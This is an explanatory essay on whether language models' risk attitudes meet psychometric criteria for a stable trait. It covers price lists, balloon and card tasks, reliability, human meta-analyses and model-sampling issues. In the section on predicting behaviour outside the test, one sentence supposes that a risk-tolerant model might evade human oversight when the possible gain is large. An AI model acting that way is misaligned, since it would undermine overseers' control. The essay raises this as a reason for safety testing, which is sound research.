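# Psychometric criteria for treating a language model's risk attitude as a stable trait

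## Risk attitudes, traits and measurement error

A risk attitude is the degree to which an agent's choices depart from expected value because outcomes are uncertain. The expected value of a gamble is the average of its payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. A risk-neutral agent considers only expected value, a risk-averse agent gives up some of it for certainty, and a risk-seeking agent gives up some of it for the chance of a larger prize. Economists and psychologists have used gambles to measure risk attitudes in people for decades, and researchers have more recently given the same gambles to language models. The models often give similar answers when asked again, and some researchers conclude that each model has its own risk attitude. Psychometrics, the theory of psychological measurement, sets conditions that this conclusion has to meet.

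### From choices to a certainty equivalent

In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, a study from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) asked language models to choose between a sure amount of tokens and a gamble that paid 20 tokens with a probability of 50% and nothing otherwise. The tokens are an invented currency with no use outside the game. The gamble's expected value is 10 tokens, and the sure amount ranged from 5 to 15 tokens in steps of one. They gave each model every choice 50 times.

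A subject that gambles when the alternative is 5 tokens and takes the sure amount when it is 15 must switch somewhere in between. To find the place, Mikaelson and colleagues fit an S-shaped curve to the share of sure choices at each amount. If the curve is Pr(sure) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bx)) for a sure amount x, it crosses 50% at x = −a/b. That crossing is the certainty equivalent, the sure amount that the subject finds exactly as good as the gamble. The risk premium is the expected value minus the certainty equivalent. OpenAI's older model GPT-4.1 had an average certainty equivalent of 7.57 tokens, so its premium was 2.43 tokens, roughly a quarter of the gamble's expected value. A risk-seeking subject has a negative premium. (Sign conventions differ, even within one study: for gambles over dollars Mikaelson and colleagues subtract the other way round, and risk aversion comes out negative.)

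The ladder's step size limits its precision. A subject that maximises expected value and breaks ties by taking the sure amount gambles at 9 tokens but not at 10. The fitted curve then crosses at about 9.5, which on this ladder indicates risk neutrality, not slight risk aversion.

### Elicitation methods

An elicitation method is any procedure that produces a risk score. The token ladder is a variant of the multiple price list, the best-known elicitation method in economics. Holt and Laury (2002) gave the classic version to students and business school staff in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*. Each of its ten rows offers a choice between a safe lottery that pays $2.00 or $1.60 and a risky one that pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher payoff rises from 10% in the first row to 100% in the last. The score is the number of safe choices. A risk-neutral person makes four, and a larger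 number indicates risk aversion.

The Balloon Analogue Risk Task replaces the list with a game. The player pumps up a balloon on a screen and earns a little with each pump (5 cents in the version that UBC Sauder's *Balloon Analog Risk Task (BART)* describes), but loses everything earned on that balloon if it bursts. More pumps count as more risk taking.

In Columbia University's *Columbia Card Task*, the player knows from the instructions how many of 32 face-down cards are gain cards, how many are loss cards, and what each is worth. The player turns cards over one at a time and may stop at any point, but the first loss card deducts points and ends the round, so the score is the number of cards turned.

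*A Domain-Specific Risk-Taking (DOSPERT) scale for adult populations* (Blais and Weber, 2006) presents a 30-item version of the DOSPERT questionnaire. Respondents rate how likely they would be to do things such as take a weekend sky-diving class or invest 10% of a year's income in a new business, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 7 (extremely likely). The researcher adds up the ratings separately for ethical, financial, health and safety, social, and recreational risks.

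Researchers can check whether the subjects that look cautious on one method also look cautious on another, but they can't directly compare levels of risk aversion, because the results come in different units (tokens, safe choices, pumps, cards and ratings). There is reason to doubt that the methods will agree, since they make different demands. A price list rewards arithmetic, the balloon game rewards learning from bursts, and a questionnaire depends on self-description. The methods also differ somewhat in what they are meant to measure. Mata, Frey and colleagues (2018), in *Risk Preference*, point out that economists usually use the term to mean a taste for options with more variable returns, while psychologists usually mean a readiness to do rewarding things that could end in loss or harm. A model could therefore accept every favourable gamble over tokens and still rate sky-diving as extremely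 unlikely, without contradiction.

### Traits, states and summaries

A trait is a lasting disposition that differs between subjects and helps to explain their behaviour in many situations. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, describe a state as a fairly rapid and reversible variation around a person's usual level. Traits allow for such variation. In an example from Mata and colleagues, intelligence can drop sharply after a lack of sleep, yet the ranking of people by intelligence holds for decades. In a language model, the closest thing to a state is probably the effect of the text before the question. For example, a long conversation about a bankruptcy might lower the certainty equivalent while it lasts.

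A subject's response to one task may also not carry over to any other. If a model chooses an even-odds gamble over a guaranteed 7 tokens but takes a guaranteed 8 over the same gamble, this establishes its switching point only for that prompt, currency and odds. It might switch at a quite different point if the currency were hospital beds.

A trait is hard to distinguish from a good summary of past choices. In expected utility theory, the standard economic account of choice under risk, an agent weighs the utilities of payoffs rather than the payoffs themselves, and is risk-averse if its utility function flattens as payoffs grow. Blais and Weber note that within this theory a risk attitude is meant as "nothing more than a descriptive label" for the shape of that function, although many people read it as a personality trait.

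GPT-4.1's answer shows how little the label explains. If the model valued x tokens at x^0.71, the gamble would be worth half of 20^0.71 to it, which is very nearly 7.57^0.71. But one adjustable number can always fit one observation, and the fit doesn't explain why the model switched there. Nor does it show whether the model dislikes uncertainty or just has less use for the second ten tokens than for the first, a distinction that Mikaelson and colleagues did not try to resolve either. The exponent becomes more useful when it predicts something new. With this type of utility function, multiplying every payoff by a constant multiplies the certainty equivalent by the same constant. A gamble for 2,000 tokens should therefore be worth 757 to GPT-4.1, which an experimenter can test.

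### How a model's answer comes about

Human subjects give somewhat different answers on different days. A language model's answers also vary, partly because its text is generated by random draws. The text is made of tokens, which here are words or pieces of words, not the currency described above. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software running the model draws one at random using those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete.

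Suppose the prompt asks for "A" or "B" and the model gives A a probability of 70% and B 30%. The sampling temperature controls how closely the draw follows those probabilities. At a temperature of 1 it follows them exactly, so about 35 of 50 runs end in A. Lower temperatures make A more likely, and at 0 the software always picks the likeliest token, so all 50 runs end in A. Higher temperatures bring the two probabilities closer together. If the model writes its reasoning before it answers, each word of the reasoning is also sampled, so two runs can reason differently and reach different choices.

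Fifty identical answers from a model at temperature 0 are much weaker evidence of a stable risk attitude than fifty identical answers from a person would be. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, warns that the most repeatable settings may be the least representative of how a model behaves in ordinary use. However, each run can start with no memory of earlier ones, which no experimenter can arrange with people.

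### True score, error and validity

The classical model of measurement splits an observed score into two parts:

X = T + E

X is the observed score, for instance the certainty equivalent from one session. T, the true score, is the average that the subject would reach over endless repetitions of the same measurement. E is the error, the amount by which this particular session missed that average. The model assumes that errors average out to zero and have nothing to do with the true scores. Across a group of subjects the variances then add up, Var(X) = Var(T) + Var(E), and reliability is the share that comes from true differences between subjects:

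reliability = Var(T) / Var(X)

Reliability is easy to confuse with stability, which is how little one subject's score varies over repetitions or rewordings. Suppose a group of models has true certainty equivalents with a standard deviation of 1 token, and the test's error has a standard deviation of 0.5 tokens. Reliability, the true variance divided by the total variance, is then a respectable 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8. In a more similar group, with a standard deviation of 0.25 tokens and the same error, reliability falls to 0.0625 / (0.0625 + 0.25) = 0.2. These models are as stable as those in the first group, but their scores barely distinguish them. A group this similar is plausible, since Mikaelson and colleagues found that, by the GPT-5.6 generation, OpenAI's models of all sizes had certainty equivalents within half a token of risk neutrality.

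Nobody can observe T, so researchers estimate reliability from scores that should agree. If two sessions have independent errors of equal size, their scores share only T, and the correlation between the scores equals the reliability. This estimate is called test–retest reliability when both sessions use the same prompts, and parallel-forms reliability when the second session rewords the questions. Questionnaires also allow a check of internal consistency, the agreement among items meant to measure the same thing. Lin gives 0.70 to 0.90 as the usual range for established human instruments.

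Measurement error also limits how strongly a score can correlate with other measures. Even when the criterion is measured perfectly, the correlation cannot exceed the square root of the test's reliability. A test with a reliability of 0.40 can therefore correlate with a criterion at about 0.63 at most, however strong the true relationship is.

High reliability does not establish what the true score measures. The term "true score" is misleading here, because anything that pushes a subject's results in the same direction every time becomes part of T. If a model favours whichever option comes first, and the sure amount always comes first, the model will look risk-averse in every session. Mikaelson and colleagues counterbalance the order of the options for this reason. Lin compares the problem to putting a clinical thermometer in boiling water, where it gives the same maximum reading each time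 and tells you very little about the water. Similarly, a model that reliably scores as risk-averse may be reproducing the balance of opinion in its training text. Or, when asked to choose between a gamble and a sure sum, it may calculate expected values where the researcher meant to measure an attitude. Repeating the test would not expose this mistake, because the calculation gives the same result every time.

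Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the attribute it is said to measure. Lin's strict, causal version requires that the attribute exist in the system and that changes in it produce changes in the score. Both conditions need evidence when the attribute is a language model's risk attitude. A scale that is valid for people is not automatically valid for a model whose training data very likely included the scale.

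### Conditions for a trait claim

Mata and colleagues judge risk preference (their term for risk attitude) in people by its stability over time, by the agreement between measures of it, and by its power to forecast behaviour. A full case for a trait also has to show that the scores do not simply reflect some other attribute, and that one underlying variable can account for the agreement. That makes five conditions:

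1. The scores repeat. New sessions, and new wordings that leave the gamble as it was, put the subjects in much the same order.
2. Different elicitation methods agree. Subjects with low certainty equivalents should also stop pumping early and turn over few cards. This is convergent validity.
3. The scores are only weakly related to measures of other attributes, such as skill at arithmetic or a tendency to agree with whatever the prompt suggests. This is discriminant validity. The boundary is not always obvious: Mata and colleagues suspect that sensation-seeking, impulsivity and several other labels largely describe the same trait as risk preference.
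4. A common factor, an unobserved variable that influences all the measures, accounts for their agreement. It need not account for everything. The general factor of intelligence covers about half the variance in test performance, and few psychologists think less of it for that.
5. The scores predict what subjects do outside the test.

Human risk preference itself meets these conditions only in part, and better on questionnaires than in choice tasks.

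The fifth condition matters most to anyone who tests a model in one setting and uses it in another. Mikaelson and colleagues describe a user who lets a model invest $1,000 as a trial and then hands over a retirement fund. The trial is informative only if something in the model carries over to the larger investment. The condition also matters for safety, since a model that tolerates risk might evade human oversight if the possible gain were large enough, and developers would prefer to learn this from a harmless test. Mikaelson and colleagues note that choices between lotteries may not predict such behavior.

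Mikaelson and colleagues tested whether risk attitudes change between small and large sums, using hypothetical gambles whose expected value ran from $10 to $10 million. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 gave up about 10% of expected value for certainty at the lowest stakes and 24% at the highest. Claude Opus 5 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash went from about 5% to about 15%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from nothing to about 8%. Two smaller models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of risk neutrality throughout. Mikaelson and colleagues conclude that no single experiment at a single scale can characterise the risk attitudes of the four larger models, which is clearly right for the size of the risk premium. But the order of the models hardly changed between $10 and $10 million, and a stable order is what a trait requires. Six models and one method are thin evidence, but they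 show that whether a risk attitude is stable enough depends on what the tester needs to know. The $10 gambles were enough to identify the most cautious of the six models, but they would have underestimated the return it would give up on a $10 million pension fund by more than half.

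## How human risk preference fares under the same tests

Researchers have tested human risk preference against most of these conditions, with thousands of subjects. Their results give a baseline for language models, because a model that fails a test may be failing it the same way people do.

### Thirty-nine measures of the same people

Frey and colleagues had 1,507 healthy adults aged 20 to 36 spend a day at a study centre in Basel or Berlin and complete 39 measures of risk taking. Twenty-two were propensity measures, in which people describe their own attitudes. These included a general question about willingness to take risks, questions about particular domains such as investment and health, and scales for sensation seeking and impulsivity. Nine were behavioural measures from eight tasks, including the balloon game, the Columbia Card Task and a multiple price list. Seven of the tasks paid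 real money. The other eight measures were frequency measures, which ask how often people smoke, drink, gamble or do other risky things.

People who called themselves risk takers mostly didn't pump the balloon further, which is evidence against a single disposition behind all of these measures. After Frey and colleagues adjusted for age, sex and study centre, the average correlation between a propensity measure and a behavioural one was 0.06, so a typical self-report accounts for less than half a percent of the variance in a typical task. The behavioural measures also correlated weakly with each other, averaging 0.08, compared with 0.20 among propensity measures and 0.18 among frequency measures. People's reported habits correlated somewhat with their stated attitudes (0.13) and almost not at all with their behaviour in the tasks (0.03).

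Correlations capture only straight-line relationships, so Frey and colleagues also ranked all participants on each measure and averaged each person's ranks. If the measures agreed perfectly, the boldest person would average close to 1 and the most cautious close to 1,507, whereas if they were unrelated, nearly everyone would average near the middle. The averages for the behavioural measures were barely more spread out than averages of random ranks would be.

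Frey and colleagues then fitted a bifactor model, in which a general factor can influence every measure directly and narrower factors account for what certain groups of measures also share. The general factor, which they call R, accounted for 61% of the explained variance. But the whole model explained only 31% of the variance in scores, so R accounted for about 19% of the total. Frey and colleagues note that similar models explain more in other fields, up to 62% in psychopathology. R accounted for little or none of the variance in the behavioural measures. Under a stricter rule for including measures, 13 of the 39 remained, none of them behavioural. The model explained 53% of the variance in these 13, half of it through R.

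R is therefore a factor of what people say about themselves, but there is evidence that it reflects more than a habit of sounding daring on questionnaires. The best comes from *The Convergent and External Validity of Risk Preference Elicitation Methods* (Bokern, Linde and colleagues, 2023), which linked the answers of 4,282 Dutch workers to official records of their savings, investments, debts and self-employment. A habit of sounding daring would not by itself change what those records show. Each self-report question was related to at least six of seven real-life behaviours, two of which (social distancing and handwashing during the pandemic) were themselves self-reported. After correction for measurement error, people one standard deviation more willing to take financial risks were 11 percentage points more likely to own stocks or bonds, in a sample where 30% did. No task was related to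 more than three of the seven behaviours, and the links were weak.

R was also stable, with a test–retest correlation of 0.85 among the 109 original participants who repeated the battery after six months. This was the second-highest figure of any measure or factor. The average correlation was 0.68 for propensity measures, 0.65 for frequency measures and 0.46 for behavioural ones, although with so few people the behavioural average could plausibly lie between 0.29 and 0.63. Frey and colleagues point out that combining measures, which tends to cancel out noise, does not by itself guarantee a stable result. A narrower factor that pooled several lottery tasks was not much more stable than the tasks themselves.

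The evidence that R is distinct from other traits is weaker. Frey and colleagues derived R partly from measures of sensation seeking and impulsivity, its closest neighbours. R does look separate from broader traits. Among 297 participants who had taken a personality test about two years earlier, it was somewhat higher in open and extraverted people and lower in conscientious and agreeable ones, and it had no systematic relation to cognitive ability. Asp, Abed and Millroth (2026), in *General risk preference comes up short when predicting risk-taking frequency*, measured general risk preference, sensation seeking and impulsivity separately in 760 people, along with how often each person did 19 risky things. General risk preference predicted the behaviour on its own, but it no longer helped once the model included impulsivity, sensation seeking and other variables. Impulsivity was the strongest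 predictor in that model. Because everyone answered only once, these data can't show whether impulsivity shapes people's stated risk preference or the two are largely the same thing. Either way, the third condition, discriminant validity, is in doubt for people too.

### The risk elicitation puzzle

Behavioural tasks that pay real money disagree with each other about people's risk preferences, though economists might still consider them a better measure than self-reports. *The Risk Elicitation Puzzle* (Pedroni et al., 2017) compared six behavioural elicitation methods in the same 1,507 people. It found no consistency across methods in where people fell on an absolute scale from risk-averse to risk-seeking, in their ranks relative to one another, or in their parameters under cumulative prospect theory, a model in which people weigh gains, losses and probabilities unevenly. People also didn't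 follow the same decision strategy from one method to the next. *The risk elicitation puzzle revisited* (Holzmeister and Stefan, 2020) compared four widely used methods in one group of subjects, and the estimates again varied considerably, both for individuals and for the group as a whole.

The utility function from the previous section, in which x tokens are worth x^r, helps show the size of the disagreement. In the lecture *Eliciting risk attitudes* (2025), the economist Paolo Crosetto presents estimates of r from several tasks. For men, r was 0.43 on the Holt and Laury price list and 0.86 in an investment game, where subjects decide how much of a sum to put into a risky asset. For an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, the first value implies a certainty equivalent of about 4 tokens, which suggests severe risk aversion. The second implies about 9 tokens, not far from the risk-neutral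 value of 10.

Some of the differences between tasks' estimates come from how the tasks are designed. A task with only a few possible choices can yield only a few values of r, and a task that ends at risk neutrality cannot identify anyone who seeks risk. Crosetto and Antonio Filippin simulated 100,000 agents with known values of r, had them play each task, and compared the estimates with the true values. *A Theoretical and Experimental Appraisal of Five Risk Elicitation Methods* (2016) reports that task mechanics explain some of the differences, but that estimates from real subjects varied more than the simulations could account for.

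A difference in level alone would not rule out a trait, because subjects could still keep the same order. The findings on ranks are stronger evidence against a trait, because the order changes too.

### Half a million respondents

Frey and colleagues studied young adults in two cities and retested a small group of them. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, pooled data on 358 measures of risk preference from 57 samples with 579,114 respondents. Their model separates random error from real change over time, so such change does not lower their reliability estimates.

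| Type of measure | Average correlation within type, Frey and colleagues | Average correlation within type, Bagaïni and colleagues | Six-month retest correlation, Frey and colleagues | Reliability, Bagaïni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propensity | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Frequency | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Behavioural | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.25 |

The average correlation over all pairs of measures was 0.17, and between measures of different types it was around 0.1 or lower. The meta-analysis confirms the gap between self-reports and tasks, and makes the tasks look even less reliable than they did in Basel and Berlin. Roughly three quarters of the differences between people on a typical task are noise. Reliability varied widely within some types of measure, such as frequency measures, where it ran from 0.91 for smoking to 0.18 for ethical risks. The most reliable group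 of behavioural measures, those about investment, reached only 0.33.

*An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability of three uncertainty preference measures* (2025) cites two common rules of thumb, that measures of the same thing should correlate at 0.5 or more and that a retest correlation of 0.8 supports reliability. None of the averages in the table reaches the threshold that applies to it, but R does reach the retest threshold.

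### How much of the disagreement is noise

Noisy measures correlate weakly even when they measure the same thing, so measurement error could explain the poor agreement among tasks. Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv (2019) made this case in *Experimenting with Measurement Error*, using a correction that requires two versions of each measure from the same person. If the errors in the two versions are independent, whatever the versions share is signal, so one can be used to correct for noise in the other. Across four elicitation methods in a sample of 819 students, the correction raised the range of correlations between methods from 0.13–0.47 to 0.19–0.71.

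Bokern and colleagues repeated the exercise with their Dutch sample, and the gains were very uneven. Correlations between different kinds of price list rose from 0.29–0.45 to 0.60–0.88. Correlations between price lists and another paid task, in which people split €75 between a certain early payment and an uncertain later one, rose from 0.20–0.22 to only 0.30–0.39. Correlations between tasks and self-reports had been at most 0.26 and ranged from 0.11 to 0.39 after the correction. Noise had hidden a good deal of agreement between similar tasks and much less between different kinds of method. Even the agreement between price lists may be somewhat inflated. If some people tend to switch near the middle of any list, they would do so on both versions. Their errors would then not be independent, and the correction would count the habit as part of their risk attitude.

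Bagaïni and colleagues found that the reliability of measures explained less than 1% of the variation in how strongly pairs of measures correlate. Whether the two measures were of the same type explained 7.5%, and whether they concerned the same domain explained 11.2%. These results need not contradict Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv, because they explain why some pairs correlate more strongly than others, not how strongly all pairs would correlate without noise. We can roughly estimate the correlations without noise by dividing each average correlation by the geometric mean of the two reliabilities. For two behavioural measures the result is 0.20 / 0.25 = 0.8, and for a behavioural and a propensity measure it is about 0.1 / √(0.25 × 0.61), or 0.26. The 0.8 is unreliable, since the correction becomes erratic when reliabilities are this low, and most of the behavioural measures in the meta-analysis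 were financial choices that resemble each other anyway. But the estimate for a behavioural and a propensity measure stays low even under this very generous correction. Frey and colleagues likewise found that the gap between these two types of measure persisted after they corrected for noise.

Another way to reduce noise is to repeat the measurements, as Crosetto, Filippin and colleagues (2026) did in *Convergent and External Validity of Risk Attitude Measurements*. In the part of the study on measurement error, 161 people completed four tasks and two questionnaires in a laboratory session. Over the next 14 days they repeated each task and questionnaire seven more times, and each evening they wrote down any risks they had taken or avoided. In an earlier talk, *External Validity of Risk Elicitation* (2025), the researchers reported that averaging over the repetitions raised test–retest reliability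 dramatically. Agreement between measures improved only slightly, and so did the correlation with the risks in the diaries, which remained "abysmally low". A sample of 161 can't estimate small correlations very precisely, but if noise had been the main problem, agreement should have improved about as much as reliability did.

### Different attributes, or preferences made on the spot

The tasks may disagree because they make different demands and so measure different things. The factor that Frey and colleagues found in the lottery tasks, for example, was weakly related to skill with numbers. Economists and their subjects also mean different things by risk. Crosetto describes an experiment in which about 7,000 people, some 2,500 of them traders, rated how risky various assets seemed. The probability of a loss fitted the ratings best, and the variance of the returns, the usual economic measure,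 did not drive them. Many laboratory tasks offer no chance of a loss, so subjects may not see them as risky.

Known odds may be another source of the mismatch. *NANCY Seminar* (2026), from the French economics research centre BETA, announced results from a follow-up with the people who had kept the diaries. They chose repeatedly between a safe option and a risky one they initially knew nothing about. The experimenters let them sample outcomes, then told them the possible outcomes, and finally told them the probabilities. According to Crosetto's lecture, choices correlated significantly with the measure of real-life risk taking only when people knew the outcomes but not the probabilities. The correlation was not significant when they knew both, as they do with a standard price list. Crosetto adds that the experiment was probably too small to settle the matter.

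Pedroni and colleagues favour a more radical explanation, that people have no ready-made risk preference for the tasks to measure. Instead, people construct one when they have to choose, using cues from the task, and different formats provide different cues. Frey and colleagues also consider this possibility, which would help to explain why self-reports do better. A person answering a question about risk taking can recall typical episodes from their own life, and these are largely the same next month and on the next questionnaire.

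These explanations are hard to tell apart. Crosetto and colleagues found that averaging improves reliability, which suggests that each task measures something lasting about a person, as it should if the tasks tap different attributes. But someone who constructs a preference from the same cues each time would also tend to repeat it. A better test would keep the gamble fixed and change only the cues. If people's rank order then changed, it would be hard to argue that the task had been measuring a lasting attitude to risk.

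### What the human results mean for language models

A language model's questionnaire answers may well not match its choices in a price list. That alone is no reason to deny that it has a risk attitude, because people would fail the same test. If researchers required a correlation of 0.5 between self-reports and tasks, they would have to reject risk preference as a human trait, even after correcting for noise.

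Showing the same gap as people is not evidence that a model's risk attitude is a stable trait. The case for a stable trait in people rests on their self-reports despite the gap, above all on R's retest correlation of 0.85 and the link to official records. A model that shows only the gap reproduces the weakest part of the human evidence. The explanation for people's consistent self-reports also does not apply easily to models. A model has no years of smoking or saving to remember, so if its questionnaire answers agree with each other, the agreement probably has another source, such as the way people in its training text describe themselves.

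Noise is also easier to rule out for a model, because an experimenter can run the same price list a thousand times and average away nearly all the randomness in the model's answers. If two price lists still rank a group of models differently, noise is not the reason. Models should therefore be compared with the noise-corrected human correlations of Bokern and colleagues, not the raw ones. The corrected correlations are 0.60 to 0.88 between price lists and 0.11 to 0.39 between tasks and self-reports.

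Most studies are likely to include too few models for a useful comparison with these benchmarks. If a researcher tests twelve models and finds a correlation of 0.3 between two methods, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.33 to 0.75. That range includes the correlation between two price lists in people, the much weaker correlation between a price list and a questionnaire, and zero.

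## What counts as one subject when the subject is a language model

A correlation describes a particular population of subjects. In a study of people, each participant is one subject. A researcher who tests language models has to decide what to count as a subject, and that decision changes what a correlation between two measures of risk attitude means.

### Models, personas and settings

The obvious population is a set of different models. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models a personality inventory and much of Frey and colleagues' risk-taking battery. If the models with high certainty equivalents also turn over many cards, then some shared factor makes models differ on both tasks. That factor could be a risk attitude, but it could also be general ability or a habit of choosing the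 option labeled B. Meyer and colleagues attribute 81–90% of the variation between models on the personality inventory to response habits of this kind, compared with 9–16% of the variation between people.

A researcher can also give one model many personas (short descriptions of a character to play). Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, got 1,250 response profiles from each model by combining 50 short biographies with varied instructions. A positive correlation across personas means that the model plays its characters coherently, so that a character who refuses the gamble also stops early in the card game. The model can do this with some knowledge of how traits go together in people and no risk attitude of its own.

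The remaining option is one model under many settings. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) used 27 combinations of temperature, random seed (which determines the random draws) and system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the conversation). A positive correlation across settings means that changing the settings moves both scores in the same direction. For example, a system prompt that urges prudence might lower both the certainty equivalent and the number of cards. But a model with a perfectly fixed risk attitude would show no correlation, because its true score would never change. A correlation near zero across settings is therefore no evidence against a trait, although it would be across different models.

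### A worked example

Suppose a researcher tests three models, A, B and C, on the token gamble and the Columbia Card Task. Each model does both tasks under three system prompts: one asks for an immediate answer, one for brief reasoning and one for a full calculation. Each cell gives the certainty equivalent in tokens, then the number of cards turned over. The numbers are invented.

| Model | Immediate answer | Brief reasoning | Full calculation | Average |
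|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.5 / 9 | 6.0 / 8 | 6.5 / 7 | 6.0 / 8 |
| B | 7.0 / 13 | 7.5 / 12 | 8.0 / 11 | 7.5 / 12 |
| C | 8.5 / 17 | 9.0 / 16 | 9.5 / 15 | 9.0 / 16 |

Across the three models' averages, the correlation is +1, so models that value the gamble more also turn over more cards. Within each model the correlation is −1, because more calculation brings the certainty equivalent closer to the risk-neutral 10 tokens and makes the model more careful about loss cards. If the number of cards instead varied at random around each model's average, the correlation within models would be about zero, but the correlation across models would still be strong.

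Analysing all nine pairs of scores together gives a correlation of 0.84, which describes neither the relationship between models nor the relationship within them. The covariance, which is the correlation before standardisation, is the sum of a between-model part and a within-model part, here 4.00 − 0.33 = 3.67. The models differ so much from each other that the between-model part far outweighs the negative within-model part.

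The two levels support different predictions. The averages correctly predict that C will turn over more cards than A. But if a developer finds a prompt that raises A's certainty equivalent and expects A to turn over more cards as a result, A will turn over fewer.

The same problem arises in studying people. *DTVEM-RE* (2026) recounts Peter Molenaar's 2004 argument that conclusions drawn from differences between people generally do not transfer to processes within a person. *Nonergodicity and Simpson's paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control* gives the example that faster people are often more accurate, but a person who tries to go faster makes more mistakes. Patterns between people and within a person can agree, as they do for height and weight, but showing that they agree requires separate evidence.

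Kocielnik and colleagues found that, across 11 models, those with higher average neuroticism scores took less risk in the card task, with a standardised coefficient of 0.63. Within models, the coefficient was −0.05. The 0.63 could be partly luck, because 11 models are few and this was one of eight pairings of a trait with a task. Noise can explain the near-zero coefficient within models. Neuroticism scores from separate sessions with the same settings correlated at only 0.10, so most of the variation within a model was noise and little remained that could correlate with card play.

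### What has to stay the same

A person remains the same subject from one session to the next without any effort from the experimenter, but a model's commercial name can refer to different systems on different days. The best way to identify a model is by its checkpoint, the set of numerical weights that a training run produced. Further training creates a new checkpoint, which may behave differently from the old one.

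One checkpoint can also behave very differently depending on its system prompt, its decoding settings (including the temperature and any rule that excludes unlikely tokens), and its reasoning budget, which is the amount of text it may write before answering. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 models text versions of 13 cognitive tasks. Only the three models that reasoned before answering surpassed people at telling target letters from similar decoys in a memory task. In a risk study, a model with room to reason might work out the expected value of a gamble that it would otherwise judge without calculation.

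Tools raise the same issue, and so does the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and feeds it instructions. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, analysed records of 80 models working in 50 harnesses. They modelled each feature of behaviour as a sum:

behaviour = overall average + task effect + harness effect + model effect + residual

The analysis then subtracted the task and harness effects. It had to exclude every harness that only one model used, because such data can't separate the harness's effect from the model's. A study that tests Claude in one harness and GPT in another has the same problem, so the "risk attitudes" it measures may be effects of the harnesses.

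For a single measurement, the researcher should fix and report the checkpoint, the temperature and every other setting. To claim a trait, the researcher should then vary everything except the checkpoint, since a lasting disposition should persist when the temperature changes. The subject should not be defined by every setting, because any inconsistency could then be attributed to a change of subject, and no result could count against the trait.

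Providers sometimes update a model without announcing it. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, cites evidence that GPT-4's performance on several benchmark tasks shifted substantially between March and June 2023, and advises researchers to record the exact version, the settings and the date. An update between two sessions could make a reliable test look unreliable, and one between the price list and the card game could hide real agreement between the two tasks. Researchers can avoid this by downloading a model whose weights are public. With a commercial model, they can alternate the two tasks on the same days and repeat a fixed set of questions throughout the study to detect at least the larger changes.

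### Related models and the effective sample size

In a study of different models, each model is one subject, no matter how many times it is run. Lin uses the term pseudoreplication for analysing repeated responses from a model as if they came from independent participants. Contreras (2026) collected 258,097 responses for *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* and weighted them so that each model counted once, giving a sample of 25.

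Even those 25 are not fully independent, since they came from 17 developers, and a developer's models often share training data and methods, and sometimes an ancestor. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, who noted in 1889 that societies with a shared history are not independent cases (*Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help*, 2022). Related models also tend to produce similar outputs. In *PhyloLM* (2024), Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri used this similarity to reconstruct known relationships among 156 models. *The One-Word Census* (2026) compared the one-word answers of 105 models. Of the 93 that had a relative in the sample, 56 were most similar to a relative, compared with about 43 expected by chance.

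A shared developer explains only part of the similarity between models' errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that, among 349 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average. Sharing a developer added about 7 percentage points, but accurate models tended to make the same mistakes even when they came from different developers. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.77 on average. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found no clear difference between related and unrelated models in how strongly their errors correlate.

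An error that all models share does little harm to a correlation across models. If every model were half a token more cautious than it would otherwise have been, their order would stay the same. Resemblance within families is more harmful, because it reduces the effective sample size, the number of independent subjects that would give an equally precise result. For an average over n subjects in families of size m, the usual formula is

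effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between members of a family. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) treats five models that voted on the same questions as one family with ρ of about 0.52. The five were worth 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.52), or about 1.6 independent models.

For a correlation between two measures, ρ is roughly the product of the family resemblances on each. With 24 models, four from each of six developers, and a resemblance of 0.7 on both measures, the product is 0.49 and the effective sample size is 24 / (1 + 3 × 0.49), or about 10. If the two measures correlate at 0.6, treating the models as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.26 to 0.81. Using the effective sample size gives an interval of about −0.06 to 0.90, which includes zero.

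Researchers can treat each model family, rather than each model, as one subject. Hou and colleagues computed their confidence intervals by resampling the 23 families in their study rather than the 54 models. Contreras repeated the factor analysis 17 times, leaving out one developer each time. The five factors stayed largely the same, except that the verbosity factor changed considerably without OpenAI's four models. When a study has fewer than about five independent models, Lin advises treating the results as a description of those models only. Mikaelson and colleagues compared risk premiums at different stakes for six models from five developers, which barely meets Lin's threshold.

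### The same score or the same rank

The stability of one subject's score is also called absolute stability. Rank-order stability means that the subjects in a group keep the same order. Psychologists measure it by correlating the subjects' scores at two points in time, and *Stick to your Role!* (2024) adapts it to language models by comparing conversations on different topics. The models in the worked example have perfect rank-order stability, since A is the most cautious and C the boldest under every prompt on both tasks. But none has absolute stability, because every score changes with the prompt.

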